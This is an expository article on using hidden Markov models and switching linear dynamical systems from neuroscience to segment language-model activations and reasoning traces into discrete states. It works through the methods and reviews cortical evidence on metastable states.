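# Segmenting language model activations into discrete states with hidden Markov models from neuroscience

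## Spike trains, transformer activations and metastable states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model of a sequence in which an unobserved process moves step by step among a small number of discrete states, each generating observations from its own probability distribution. Neuroscientists fit HMMs to simultaneous recordings of many neurons. The fitted model divides the recording into segments in which one firing pattern persists for a while before another abruptly replaces it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied the same family of methods to large language models, which produce a long record of internal activity as they work through a problem. For example, in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) looked for discrete states in models trained to reason step by step. Researchers still disagree about whether such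 states exist or whether the method imposes sharp boundaries on activity that changes smoothly.

### Spikes and firing rates

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, so the cell's activity can be recorded as a list of spike times, called a spike train. Dividing the number of spikes in a short window by the window's length gives a firing rate, so seven spikes in half a second is a rate of 14 spikes per second. Spike trains in the cortex look erratic. The same cell fires at different moments each time an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, so one second of spikes from a single neuron provides little information.

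Recording several neurons at once helps a great deal, because a vector of firing rates, one per neuron, can then describe the population at each moment. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with nine neurons from the gustatory cortex, the taste area, of a rat that waits for a drop of flavoured liquid and then receives it. Each state is a vector of nine firing rates, which typically lasts between 300 milliseconds and 3 seconds before a new one replaces it.

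Simultaneous recording also matters because the switches between states come at a different time on every trial. An experimenter who records one neuron today and another tomorrow has to average over trials to combine them, which turns sharp jumps into a gradual ramp. Averaging would hide most of the findings that La Camera, Fontanini and Mazzucato (2019) review in *Cortical computations via metastable activity*.

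### Tokens, layers and reasoning traces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and a transformer handles each token in the same way. It looks up a vector for the token (the embedding) and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. In the notation of *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), with $x_l$ for the vector before layer $l$ and $F_l$ for what the layer computes,

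$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream at any layer as the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier token positions into the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

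An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Machine-learning papers often call it a hidden state, but the unobserved state of an HMM has the same name. We therefore call the HMM's discrete variable the latent state, which takes values from 1 to $K$.

The coordinates of an activation are not quite like neurons. Unlike an electrode, which sits next to a particular cell, a coordinate of the residual stream does not correspond to any particular thing. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

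The vectors are also long. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) gives 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers for GPT-2-small, a standard test model, and 28 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers for Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 61 layers and a width of 7,168 for the Pro version of that model. Its residual stream carries four parallel vectors at each position, 28,672 numbers in all, so a researcher has to choose which vector or combination of vectors to treat as the activation.

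Many current models write a long passage of working before they answer. A reasoning trace is that passage together with the activations along it. The passage can be much longer than the answer. In one example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line program of 103 tokens. *TRACE* (2026) reports a more ordinary length, with DeepSeek-R1's traces averaging 2,773 tokens, or 124 sentences, in one experiment. Running a trace of that length through a network the size of Qwen3-0.6B and keeping the activations from every layer produces 77,644 vectors, or about 80 million numbers.

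The main reason to look for states is that nobody can read 80 million numbers. If a model spends its trace in a handful of recurring patterns, a sequence such as 1, 3, 1, 2 with the times of the switches would summarise thousands of activations. It might also show when the model changes what it is doing, say from calculating to checking. The text can lag behind such changes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites experiments in which activations carried information about whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing the relevant reasoning. This information was enough to stop some traces early with little or no loss of performance. La Camera and colleagues remark that people experience their own thinking as a series of distinct episodes, and that it is natural to expect distinct neural patterns behind them. This intuition is a reason to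 look for such patterns, but it is not evidence that they exist, least of all in a transformer.

### Markov chains

The simplest description of a sequence of states is a Markov chain. Its one assumption is that the probability of the next state depends on the present state and on nothing earlier. With two states, four numbers then say everything about how the sequence moves:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

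Each row of the matrix gives the present state and each column the next one. A chain in state 1 stays there with probability 0.95 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.05, and a chain in state 2 stays there with probability 0.90. These probabilities of staying, called self-transition probabilities, are on the diagonal. A visit to a state with self-transition probability $p$ lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average, which is 20 steps for state 1 and 10 for state 2. Since visits to the two states alternate, the chain spends two thirds of its time in state 1 in the long run.

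That last figure does not measure persistence. If both rows of the transition matrix were (2/3, 1/3), the chain would still spend two thirds of its time in state 1, but each state would be drawn independently of the one before, and visits would average 3 steps in state 1 and 1.5 steps in state 2. Both chains occupy each state equally often, so telling them apart requires the order in which the states occur.

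If we change only the second row of the original matrix, to (0, 1), the chain stays in state 1 for about 20 steps, then moves to state 2 permanently.

### What metastability means

Physicists first used the word "metastable" for behaviour like that of the one-way chain. For example, water can stay liquid below zero degrees for a long time before it suddenly freezes into its final state. Brinkman and colleagues instead use the word for a system that moves repeatedly among many configurations of comparable probability and has no final state. Their main example is a small magnet at low temperature. Either most of its atoms point up or most point down, and the two arrangements are equally probable. Heat jostles the atoms, and occasionally the whole magnet flips. Its magnetisation averages zero over a long enough time, although at almost any given moment it is strongly magnetised in one direction.

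A metastable state is a recurring pattern of activity that lasts much longer than the switches between patterns. La Camera and colleagues report that states in cortex last roughly ten times as long as the switches between them.

*Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates metastability with a ball in a landscape with two wells, where random kicks push the ball in different directions. The ball stays near the bottom of one well for a long time, until a run of kicks happens to carry it over the hill. The weaker the kicks, the longer it stays. A region is metastable if the ball, once inside, has a high probability of staying. In a Markov chain, this corresponds to a self-transition probability close to 1. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective threshold for how close it must be, and that the choice depends on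 the application.

In *Metastability demystified*, Hancock, Rosas and colleagues reserve "metastable" for systems whose own dynamics draw them towards a region and then push them out of it. They call a system that would stay in one region forever without noise, like the ball, multistable. The distinction matters for understanding the mechanism, but it is hard to recover from data. Rossi and colleagues show a noisy two-well system and a noiseless chaotic one whose time series look alike, both with exponentially distributed visit lengths. Brinkman and colleagues' definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so it is more useful for a network whose mechanism is uncertain.

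It excludes regimes that occur only once, which Rossi and colleagues count as metastable, of the "non-repeatable" kind. A reasoning trace can easily consist of such regimes. A model that restates the problem, works on it and then gives the answer has gone through three stages in order, and an HMM with three latent states will find them. Because each stage occurs only once, such a trace is more like supercooled water than the flipping magnet.

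### Four requirements for an operating regime

An HMM returns latent states whatever the data, so finding them does not show that a language model has operating regimes. A latent state counts as an operating regime if it meets four requirements.

1. It persists. Visits last much longer than switches.
2. It recurs. The same pattern returns after the model has left it, within a trace and preferably across traces on different problems.
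3. It is separated from the other states. Activations gather around distinct patterns, and few lie in between.
4. Imposing it changes behaviour. When a researcher forces the activations into the pattern, the model goes on differently, in the way the state would predict.

Every study that follows is judged against these four criteria, and all four are necessary. Persistence and recurrence are not enough on their own. If we call the left half of a slow pendulum's swing state 1 and the right half state 2, both states persist and recur, even though the motion is smooth and the border is arbitrary. Requiring separation excludes the pendulum, but not a trace that alternates between English prose and computer code. Its activations might well fall into two distinct groups that persist and recur but reflect only which kind of text is present. Only an intervention can show that a state affects what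 the model writes. Harrasse and colleagues define their states as persistent, identifiable from the activations, and in control of how later activations develop. Their definition overlaps a good deal with the four criteria, but influence on later activations is a weaker requirement than influence on what the model writes.

### Where the comparison with a brain is weak

Randomness occurs throughout a brain's activity, but it enters a transformer only when the next token is drawn. Given the same tokens, a transformer computes the same activations, apart from rounding differences between runs, and DeepSeek-V4's engineers wrote low-level code to remove even those. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) uses 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 competition problems, generated with moderate randomness in the choice of tokens. Without that randomness, the 100 traces for each problem would have been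 identical.

A network without internal noise can still have metastable states. Brinkman and colleagues describe large, fully deterministic networks of model neurons that hop among firing patterns at seemingly random times. But without internal noise, fixing the text also fixes the activations, so any latent state computed from them is a function of the text. A physiologist can ask what a rat's cortex does beyond responding to the stimulus, but this question needs much more careful framing for a language model, especially because the text the model generates becomes its input. Rossi and colleagues separate spontaneous switches from those driven by an outside influence, and it is unclear which kind a switch is if it follows a sentence the model has just written.

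The next state of a Markov chain depends only on its present state, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to its entire context at every step. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changed the first token of a reasoning trace, held the text after it fixed, and let the model continue. The length of the remaining reasoning changed substantially, and blocking attention to that first token reduced the change. So a pattern can last in a transformer simply because the model can still attend to the words that evoke it. In cortex, the leading models explain persistence by groups of strongly connected neurons that keep one another firing. A plain transformer has no such loop within a layer. What layer 20 computes at one token can directly affect later tokens only at layer 21 and above, and it can affect lower layers only through the token the model writes.

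This contrast is weaker for the hybrid models of 2026 than for GPT-2, because some of their layers carry a compressed running memory from token to token instead of consulting each earlier token separately. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 17 of 27 documented releases from 2026 as hybrids of different memory mechanisms. In some of the largest, including Qwen3.8-2.4T and Kimi K3, three in four layers use a running memory. The contrast still holds for now, because all 11 leading open models the paper compares have some way to retrieve individual tokens.

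Neuroscientists measure the duration of cortical states in milliseconds, but a transformer has only steps, one per token. A state's duration in tokens depends on how wordy the model is and how its vocabulary splits words. Some researchers count sentences instead, but these are no more uniform. In a second experiment in *TRACE*, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 20 tokens per sentence and QwQ-32B about 130. With a self-transition probability of 0.9 per sentence, an average visit to a state lasts ten sentences in both models, which is about 200 tokens in DeepSeek-R1 and 1,300 in QwQ-32B.

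## How a hidden Markov model segments spike trains

Spikes can arrive at any moment, so the experimenter chooses a bin width, cuts the recording into bins and counts each neuron's spikes in each one. With nine neurons and 50 ms bins, a 14-second trial becomes 280 vectors of nine small whole numbers. In *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation*, Li and La Camera (2025) used 50 ms bins on recordings from rat gustatory cortex and got similar results with widths from 20 to 100 ms.

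### The Poisson model

A latent state in this model is a list of firing rates, one per neuron. Write $z_t$ for the latent state in bin $t$, $y_{nt}$ for the spike count of neuron $n$ in that bin, $\lambda_{nk}$ for the firing rate of neuron $n$ in state $k$, and $\Delta$ for the bin width. The count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for events that occur independently at a constant rate:

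$$P(y_{nt}=c \mid z_t=k) = \frac{(\lambda_{nk}\Delta)^{c}\, e^{-\lambda_{nk}\Delta}}{c!}$$

The mean and variance of the count are both $\lambda_{nk}\Delta$, so counts vary widely from bin to bin. A neuron with an expected count of 1 fires no spikes in 37% of bins, one spike in another 37% and two or more in the rest. A single bin is therefore weak evidence about the state.

Given the state, the model treats the neurons as independent, so the emission distribution is a product over the $N$ neurons:

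$$e_k(y_t) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_{nt} \mid z_t = k)$$

The neurons still fire together to some extent, because they all change their rates when the state switches. In this model, all correlations between neurons come from these shared rate changes.

The states follow a Markov chain. From here on its transition matrix is $\Gamma$, and the entry $\gamma_{jk}$ is the probability of moving from state $j$ to state $k$. If $\pi_k$ is the probability of starting in state $k$, a sequence of states and counts has the joint probability

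$$P(y_{1:T}, z_{1:T}) = \pi_{z_1} e_{z_1}(y_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} \gamma_{z_{t-1} z_t}\, e_{z_t}(y_t).$$

*Hidden Markov Models* (Linderman, 2025) introduces the HMM as a mixture model with dependence over time. An ordinary mixture model assigns each time bin to a cluster regardless of the order of the bins. An HMM also uses the bins before and after to infer each bin's state, through the transition matrix $\Gamma$.

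The likelihood is the probability of the counts alone, found by summing the joint probability of counts and states over every possible sequence of states. With three states and 280 bins, there are more than $10^{133}$ sequences. The model is usable only because a recursion computes the same sum with a few multiplications per bin.

### The forward and backward passes

Let $f_t(k)$ be the probability of state $k$ in bin $t$ given the counts up to and including that bin. To get it from the previous bin, first push the old probabilities through the transition matrix, then multiply by how well each state predicts the new count, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

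$$f_t(k) = \frac{1}{c_t}\, e_k(y_t) \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{t-1}(j)\, \gamma_{jk}$$

The scaling constant $c_t$ is the probability of the new count given all the earlier ones. The product of these constants is the likelihood of the whole sequence, so one pass through the data is enough to compute it. Linderman points out that rescaling also keeps the values within floating-point range, which unscaled products of probabilities leave over a long series.

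Suppose a model with two states, A and B, describes the spikes of two neurons in 50 ms bins. In state A the expected counts per bin are (1, 0.25), or 20 and 5 spikes per second. In state B they are (0.25, 1). Each state has a self-transition probability of 0.95. The system is certainly in A, and then the first neuron is silent and the second fires once in each of the next three bins, giving counts of (0, 1).

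State A produces this count with probability $e^{-1} \times 0.25\,e^{-0.25} = 0.072$, and state B with probability $e^{-0.25} \times e^{-1} = 0.287$, four times as much. Before the first count the probability of B is 0.05, from the transition matrix alone. After it, the probability is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 4}{0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 1} = 0.17.$$

The same two operations give the probability of B in the next bins. The transition matrix changes 0.17 to 0.21, and the second count raises this to 0.51. After the third count, it is 0.81. Neuroscientists usually assign a bin to a state only if the state's probability is at least 0.8, and B reaches that threshold in the third bin, 150 ms after the first count began. The constants $c_t$ are 0.082, 0.116 and 0.181, and their product, the likelihood of the three counts, is about 0.0017. The constants increase because each count of (0, 1) is less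 surprising than the one before.

All this uses only the past. If the next two bins also look like B, the first bin was probably B as well, and a backward pass adds that information. Let $b_t(k)$ be the probability of all the later counts if the state in bin $t$ is $k$. It starts from $b_T(k) = 1$ at the end of the recording and runs towards the beginning:

$$b_t(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \gamma_{kj}\, e_j(y_{t+1})\, b_{t+1}(j)$$

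The posterior probability of state $k$ in bin $t$, which is its probability given the entire recording, is proportional to $f_t(k)\,b_t(k)$. In the example, the backward pass changes the state probabilities most in the first bin.

| Bin | Probability of B before the count | After the count | Given all three counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

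Someone acting on a state while it is happening can use only the middle column, because the last column depends on future spike counts.

### Expectation-maximisation

The example assumed that we knew the rates and the transition matrix, but in practice we have only the counts. Expectation-maximisation starts with a guess at the rates and transition matrix and alternates between two steps. It uses the forward and backward passes to infer the states from the current estimates, then uses those states to update the estimates. Each state's new rate is an average of the counts, weighted by how probable that state is in each time bin.

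The expectation step runs both passes with the current parameters. It produces the posterior probability $q_t(k)$ of each state in each bin, and the probability $\xi_t(j,k)$ of state $j$ in bin $t$ followed by state $k$ in bin $t+1$. The maximisation step uses these as weights:

$$\hat\lambda_{nk}\Delta = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t(k)\, y_{nt}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t(k)}, \qquad \hat\gamma_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \xi_t(j,k)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} q_t(j)}$$

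The new expected count for a neuron in state $k$ is its average count across bins, weighted by the probability of state $k$ in each bin. The new probability of moving from state $j$ to state $k$ is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of bins in state $j$ that are followed by another bin. Then the expectation step runs again.

For HMMs, this procedure is called Baum-Welch. According to *Parameter estimation of hidden Markov models* (2024), Baum and Welch first worked separately on the posterior probabilities of the states, then together on re-estimating the parameters. Dempster, Laird and Rubin described the general method later, in 1977.

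No iteration can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum, where small changes to the parameters make the fit worse even though a very different set would fit better. Researchers usually guard against this by starting many times from random parameters. *Dynamics of multi-stable states during ongoing and evoked cortical activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2015) used five starts for each number of states. Li and La Camera used 100 and compared the results with those from 1,000. The selected number of states differed in at most 20% of cases, and then by only one. Starting from clusters of similar bins instead of random parameters brought no improvement.

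Another problem is that small samples can produce firing-rate estimates of zero. The first neuron never fires in the example's three bins, so a maximisation step on those bins would set its rate to zero in both states, making any later spike from that neuron impossible under the model. Li and La Camera replace rates close to zero with 0.001 spikes per second, and drop neurons that never reach 1 spike per second.

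### Posterior and Viterbi decoding

Decoding means assigning a state to each bin once the parameters are fixed. Posterior decoding takes each bin separately and picks the state with the highest $q_t(k)$, and most authors leave the bin blank if no state reaches 0.8. Viterbi decoding looks for the single most probable sequence of states. It follows the forward recursion with the sum replaced by a maximum,

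$$v_t(k) = e_k(y_t) \max_j \, v_{t-1}(j)\,\gamma_{jk},$$

and records which $j$ gave the maximum at each step, so that one can trace the best sequence back from the end.

The two methods give different results for the three bins in the example. Of the eight possible sequences, BBB has 61% of the posterior probability, AAA has 18% and ABB has 15%. Viterbi decoding therefore assigns B to all three bins. Posterior decoding with the 0.8 threshold assigns B only to the third bin and leaves the first two blank. The results are much closer on most recordings, but Viterbi decoding never leaves a bin blank, so its output doesn't show where the evidence was weak.

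A state can have a high posterior probability even when it fits the data poorly, because the posterior only compares the model's states with one another. Suppose the first count after certainty in A had been (0, 6). The probability of B would have jumped from 0.05 to more than 0.99, even though a system in state B produces that count in only about 4 bins out of 10,000. Long stretches of high posterior probabilities can therefore occur in data that no state describes well, and they do not show that the states are separated in the sense of the third requirement for an operating regime.

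### How many states

Expectation-maximisation needs the number of states $K$ in advance. The textbook way to choose it is to fit models with different $K$ on part of the data and pick the $K$ that gives the highest likelihood on the rest. A model with too few states fits badly, while one with too many should fit noise in the training data and do worse on new data.

Choosing the number of states by held-out likelihood often fails with spike trains, because the likelihood may have no clear maximum. Li and La Camera found that it levelled off as they added states when they used artificial data generated from a ten-state HMM. In the cortical recordings, it rose for every number of states they tried.

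Surplus states do not lower the likelihood because the fitting procedure can turn each one into a noisy copy of an existing state and let the chain move between the copies. When Li and La Camera fitted 12 states to the ten-state data, the two extra states had nearly the same firing rates as two of the true ones, and the 12-state model described held-out data about as well as the ten-state model. They call this over-segmentation. Since the copies produce the same counts, the data cannot determine how often the chain moves between them, so the self-transition probabilities are no longer meaningful either.

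The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids held-out data and charges for parameters instead. A Poisson HMM has $K(K-1)$ free transition probabilities and $KN$ firing rates. With $LL(K)$ for the log-likelihood on the training data and $T$ for the total number of bins,

$$\mathrm{BIC}(K) = -2\,LL(K) + \left[K(K-1) + KN\right] \ln T,$$

and the best model is the one with the lowest value. Consider a recording of nine neurons over 36 trials of 14 seconds, which makes 10,080 bins of 50 ms. Going from three states to four adds 15 parameters. BIC accepts the fourth state only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 69. The older Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces $\ln T$ with 2 and would accept a rise of just over 15.

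Li and La Camera acknowledge that BIC has no proper theoretical justification here. Its derivation assumes a regular model, in which different parameters give different distributions, and an HMM with duplicate states violates that assumption. The case for using BIC is that it performs well in tests.

Earlier work chose the number of states less strictly. Mazzucato and colleagues fitted models with 10 to 20 states to activity recorded without a stimulus, and with up to 40 states to activity after a stimulus, then kept the model with the highest likelihood. They removed excess states during decoding by keeping a state only where its probability exceeded 0.8 for at least 50 consecutive milliseconds.

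### Rapid switching and the sticky model

Surplus states also tend to make the decoded sequence flicker between states. Each row of $\Gamma$ sums to 1, so the more states there are to move to, the less probability may remain for staying. If both self-transition probabilities in the two-neuron example are lowered from 0.95 to 0.5, the neighbouring bins contribute nothing, and a single count of (0, 1) puts the probability of B at 0.8. A system that stays in A produces a count that favours B this strongly in about one bin out of eleven, so one second of unbroken A would appear to contain about two visits to B.

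Li and La Camera argue that such switches cannot be real in their recordings. Spikes are irregular even when the underlying firing rate is constant, and many of the decoded switches happened too quickly for a change in rate to show up in the spikes. In one cortical recording, BIC selected eight states, and the decoding switched between them implausibly quickly, given that cortical states usually last a few hundred milliseconds or more. A milder correction, a prior distribution that favours high self-transition probabilities without enforcing them, reduced the number of states to seven but did not stop the rapid switching.

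To prevent the flicker, they require every self-transition probability to be at least 0.8, which with 50 ms bins means a mean state duration of at least 250 ms. The algorithm runs Baum-Welch as usual unless a self-transition probability settles below 0.8. It then restores the transition matrix and firing rates from the last iteration at which all the self-transition probabilities were above 0.8, shuffles the rate vectors among the states, and tries again. It either finds a solution that meets the minimum or fails to converge. On the recording just described, it converged only for two or three states. BIC chose three, and the flicker disappeared.

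The floor on the probability of staying in a state has to change with the bin width $\Delta$. For a minimum mean duration $D$, the floor is $1 - \Delta/D$, so a 250 ms minimum corresponds to 0.6 with 100 ms bins, 0.8 with 50 ms bins and 0.9 with 25 ms bins. Li and La Camera fitted all three versions to one recording and found nearly the same states, with firing rates that differed by 0.9 spikes per second on average.

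The sticky model with BIC was tested on 72 artificial datasets whose true states were known. The datasets came from Markov chains with between 2 and 25 states, and each state had random firing rates of up to 30 spikes per second. With 20 neurons, BIC generally recovered the true number of states. With 10 neurons, it gave too few when there were 20 or more states. AIC and the maximum of the held-out likelihood both tended to give too many. When the fitted model had the right number of states, its decoding was practically identical to that of the model that generated the data.

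They also fitted sticky models with two to eight states to a real recording and generated new spikes from each fit, so that the artificial data would resemble the recording. Selecting the number of states by BIC gave the correct number when there were up to six, and too few when there were more.

The 72 random chains all had self-transition probabilities between 0.8 and 1, so the floor was correct by construction, and every test dataset contained discrete states. The tests therefore show that the method finds such states when they exist, but not how it handles activity that drifts smoothly.

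The shuffled controls help only partly. When Li and La Camera put the bins of the artificial data in random order, the sticky algorithm did not converge on any of the 72 datasets, as expected of a method that assumes states persist. When they shifted each neuron's spike train by a different random interval, which destroys the coordination between neurons but leaves each train almost intact, the algorithm still returned states, though the number of states did not match the true number well.

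Because of the floor, the algorithm rejects any solution in which a state does not persist, so the persistence of states in a sticky model cannot count as evidence for the first requirement for an operating regime. Convergence is more informative because it can fail. Li and La Camera take a failure to converge as a sign that an HMM is probably the wrong model for the data. They add that some systems have truly short-lived states, and for these the floor should be lower.

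### Dwell times

An HMM also makes an assumption about how long visits last, whatever the floor. For a state with self-transition probability $p$, a visit of exactly $d$ bins consists of $d-1$ stays and one departure, so its probability is

$$P(d) = p^{\,d-1}(1-p).$$

The length of a visit to a state follows a geometric distribution (exponential in continuous time) with mean $1/(1-p)$ bins, where $p$ is the probability of staying in the state from one bin to the next. The most probable length is always a single bin, however high $p$ is. With $p = 0.95$ and 50 ms bins, the mean visit is one second, but half of all visits end within 14 bins (0.7 seconds) and one in twenty lasts just one bin. The distribution is also memoryless, so a visit that has already lasted two seconds has the same expected time left as one that has just begun.

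Many processes do not behave like this. A state that corresponds to a task of fixed size, such as writing one line of algebra, would have durations clustered around a typical value, but the fitted model would still assign the highest probability to the shortest durations.

The geometric assumption constrains the decoded durations only loosely, because the data can outweigh it. If the spike counts strongly favour state B for exactly 20 bins on every trial, the decoded visits will last about 20 bins. A histogram of decoded durations can therefore show that the assumption is wrong, but the decoding rule also affects the histogram. For example, requiring visits to last at least 50 consecutive milliseconds removes the shortest ones, which are the most probable under the geometric assumption. Hidden semi-Markov models replace the geometric distribution with one that the researcher specifies or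 estimates for each state, but they have more parameters and are slower to fit.

### Signals that move within a state

In a Poisson HMM the firing rates stay constant during a visit, and all variation around them is noise that is independent from bin to bin. Many signals do not hold still in this way. The simplest extension is the autoregressive HMM, in which each state has a rule for how the observation moves. For an observation $y_t$ made of real numbers,

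$$y_t = A_{z_t}\, y_{t-1} + b_{z_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q_{z_t}).$$

The matrix $A_k$ and vector $b_k$ belong to state $k$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $Q_k$. If every $A_k$ is zero, the model is an ordinary HMM with Gaussian emissions, and state $k$ has mean $b_k$.

A one-dimensional example shows what the extra term does. Let state 1 have the rule $y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + 1$, which draws the signal towards 10, and let state 2 have $y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} - 1$, which draws it towards −10. If the system has settled at 10 and switches to state 2, then without noise the signal goes to 8, 6.2 and 4.6, and 20 steps after the switch it has only reached −7.6. Because the signal changes gradually after an instantaneous switch, an ordinary HMM would need several intermediate states to follow the descent, and all of them would be artefacts.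 The example also complicates the requirement of separation. The signal passes through the same values on the way down under state 2 as on the way up under state 1, so identifying the state requires knowing the signal's direction as well as its value.

A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) adds one more layer. The moving quantity is now an unobserved continuous vector $x_t$, usually with far fewer dimensions than the recording, and the observations are a noisy linear function of it. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, give the equations in essentially this form:

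$$z_t \mid z_{t-1} \sim \Gamma_{z_{t-1}}, \qquad x_t = A_{z_t} x_{t-1} + b_{z_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + d + \eta_t$$

Here $\Gamma_j$ is row $j$ of the transition matrix, $C$ and $d$ map the continuous vector to the observations, and $\eta_t$ is observation noise. If we observe $x_t$ directly, the model reduces to an autoregressive HMM. With $K = 1$, the model never switches between states and becomes an ordinary linear dynamical system, which is a convenient null model for testing the switching version. To model the effect of a known input $u_t$ separately from the system's own motion, a researcher can add a term $V_{z_t} u_t$ to the equation for $x_t$, as in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021).

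An SLDS is harder to fit than an HMM. The exact distribution of $x_t$ depends on the whole history of discrete states, and the number of possible histories multiplies by $K$ at every step. The forward pass cannot merge these histories as it does in an HMM, so researchers use approximations. Linderman's *Fitting (Switching) Linear Dynamical Systems* describes a variational form of expectation-maximisation, which replaces the exact posterior distribution with a simpler one. Linderman and colleagues instead draw random samples of the states and parameters. To choose a starting point, they compress the observations with a method related to principal component analysis, then fit an autoregressive HMM to the result. Choosing the number of discrete states is no easier than for an HMM.

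In a standard SLDS, the chance of a switch depends only on the current discrete state, not on the continuous vector $x_t$, so visits to a state have geometric lengths. Linderman and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated point that circles an oval track under four linear rules, two for the straights and two for the bends. The rule should change when the point reaches the end of a straight, but a standard SLDS fitted to these data switched at random times and generated paths that looked nothing like laps. In their recurrent SLDS, the transition probabilities depend on $x_{t-1}$ through a logistic regression, which divides the space into regions with flat borders, each with its own rule. This model recovered the four rules and generated regular laps.

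The greater flexibility makes the model harder to interpret. With enough regions, a recurrent SLDS can approximate almost any smooth curved motion with short linear pieces. Linderman and colleagues also fitted one to the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos governed by three smooth equations with no discrete states, and the approximation was good. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a further problem, in which models oscillate between two rules when the trajectory runs close to a border between regions. This is another form of the flicker seen in the Poisson HMM.

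*Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025) uses the recurrent SLDS to approximate a smooth nonlinear system with linear segments. The recordings came from the motor cortex of people who moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface. The fit with three continuous dimensions and two discrete states produced trajectories that closely matched those of a linear dynamical system with no switching.

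## What the segmentation found in cortex and how its reading is disputed

Neuroscientists have found sequences of metastable states in many cortical areas of monkeys, rats and mice, but they disagree about how to interpret them. An HMM describes any recording as a series of jumps, even if the activity changes gradually, as larger recordings now suggest it does in one well-studied area.

### State sequences in prefrontal and gustatory cortex

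In the 1990s, Abeles, Seidemann, Gat and colleagues fitted HMMs to the activity of groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to locate a target after a delay. La Camera and colleagues count two of the results among the most significant early findings. States that appeared in response to a stimulus recurred during most of the recording, including when there was no stimulus. The correlation between two neurons also changed with the state, so it could not simply reflect how they were connected.

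Jones and colleagues (2007) applied the method to neurons in rat gustatory cortex. After a drop of sucrose or quinine, the neurons went through a reliable sequence of states that depended on the taste, although the switches came at different times on different trials. The taste itself might impose such a sequence, so Mazzucato and colleagues also examined the five seconds before a taste arrived or a tone announced one. They analyzed 167 neurons in 27 simultaneously recorded groups and found sequences of states in this period too. About half of the neurons had three or more distinct firing rates across the states, so the cortex was not just switching on and off.

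In *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, La Camera and Fontanini (2023) looked for states that correspond to the steps of a decision. They recorded from four mice over 16 sessions, with an average of 198 trials and only five neurons per session. On each trial, a mouse tasted one of four liquids at a central spout. After a delay, it had to lick the left spout for sucrose or quinine and the right spout for maltose or sucrose octaacetate. Each side had one sweet and one bitter taste, so a mouse could not solve the task by sweetness alone.

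The fits gave between three and eight states per session, and an average visit to a state lasted 577 ms. Lang and colleagues then checked which states occurred more often on some kinds of trial than on others. Four states distinguished sweet from bitter, eight correlated with the side the taste indicated, and seven correlated with the side the mouse chose. Only error trials can separate the indicated side from the chosen side. On a scale where the taste arrives at 0 and the mouse decides at 1, the mean onset was 0.14 for the sweet-or-bitter states, 0.41 for the indicated side and 0.67 for the chosen side. The states came in that order in 313 of the 362 trials that had at least two of these kinds of state.

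However, the complete progression is mostly pieced together from different trials and sessions. States of these three kinds appeared in only about a third of the 3,160 trials, and only three of the 16 sessions had both a sweet-or-bitter state and a decision-related state. Lang and colleagues attribute the gaps to the small number of neurons, which is plausible, but it remains unclear whether an individual mouse goes through all three stages on a single trial.

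### Why a clustered network hops between patterns

All these findings rely on HMMs, but simulated networks of spiking neurons provide a separate reason to expect discrete states in cortex.

The networks contain excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with stronger connections within certain groups of excitatory neurons, called clusters, than between them. When a cluster becomes active, its neurons excite one another and keep the activity going. They also drive inhibitory neurons, which hold back the other clusters, so only a few can be active at once. Each combination of active clusters is a pattern of firing rates that tends to sustain itself. La Camera and colleagues give an example with 30 clusters, where such patterns appear once connections within a cluster are about 4.2 times as strong as those outside. A neuron's firing rate depends on how many clusters are active, which explains how one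 neuron can have several rates.

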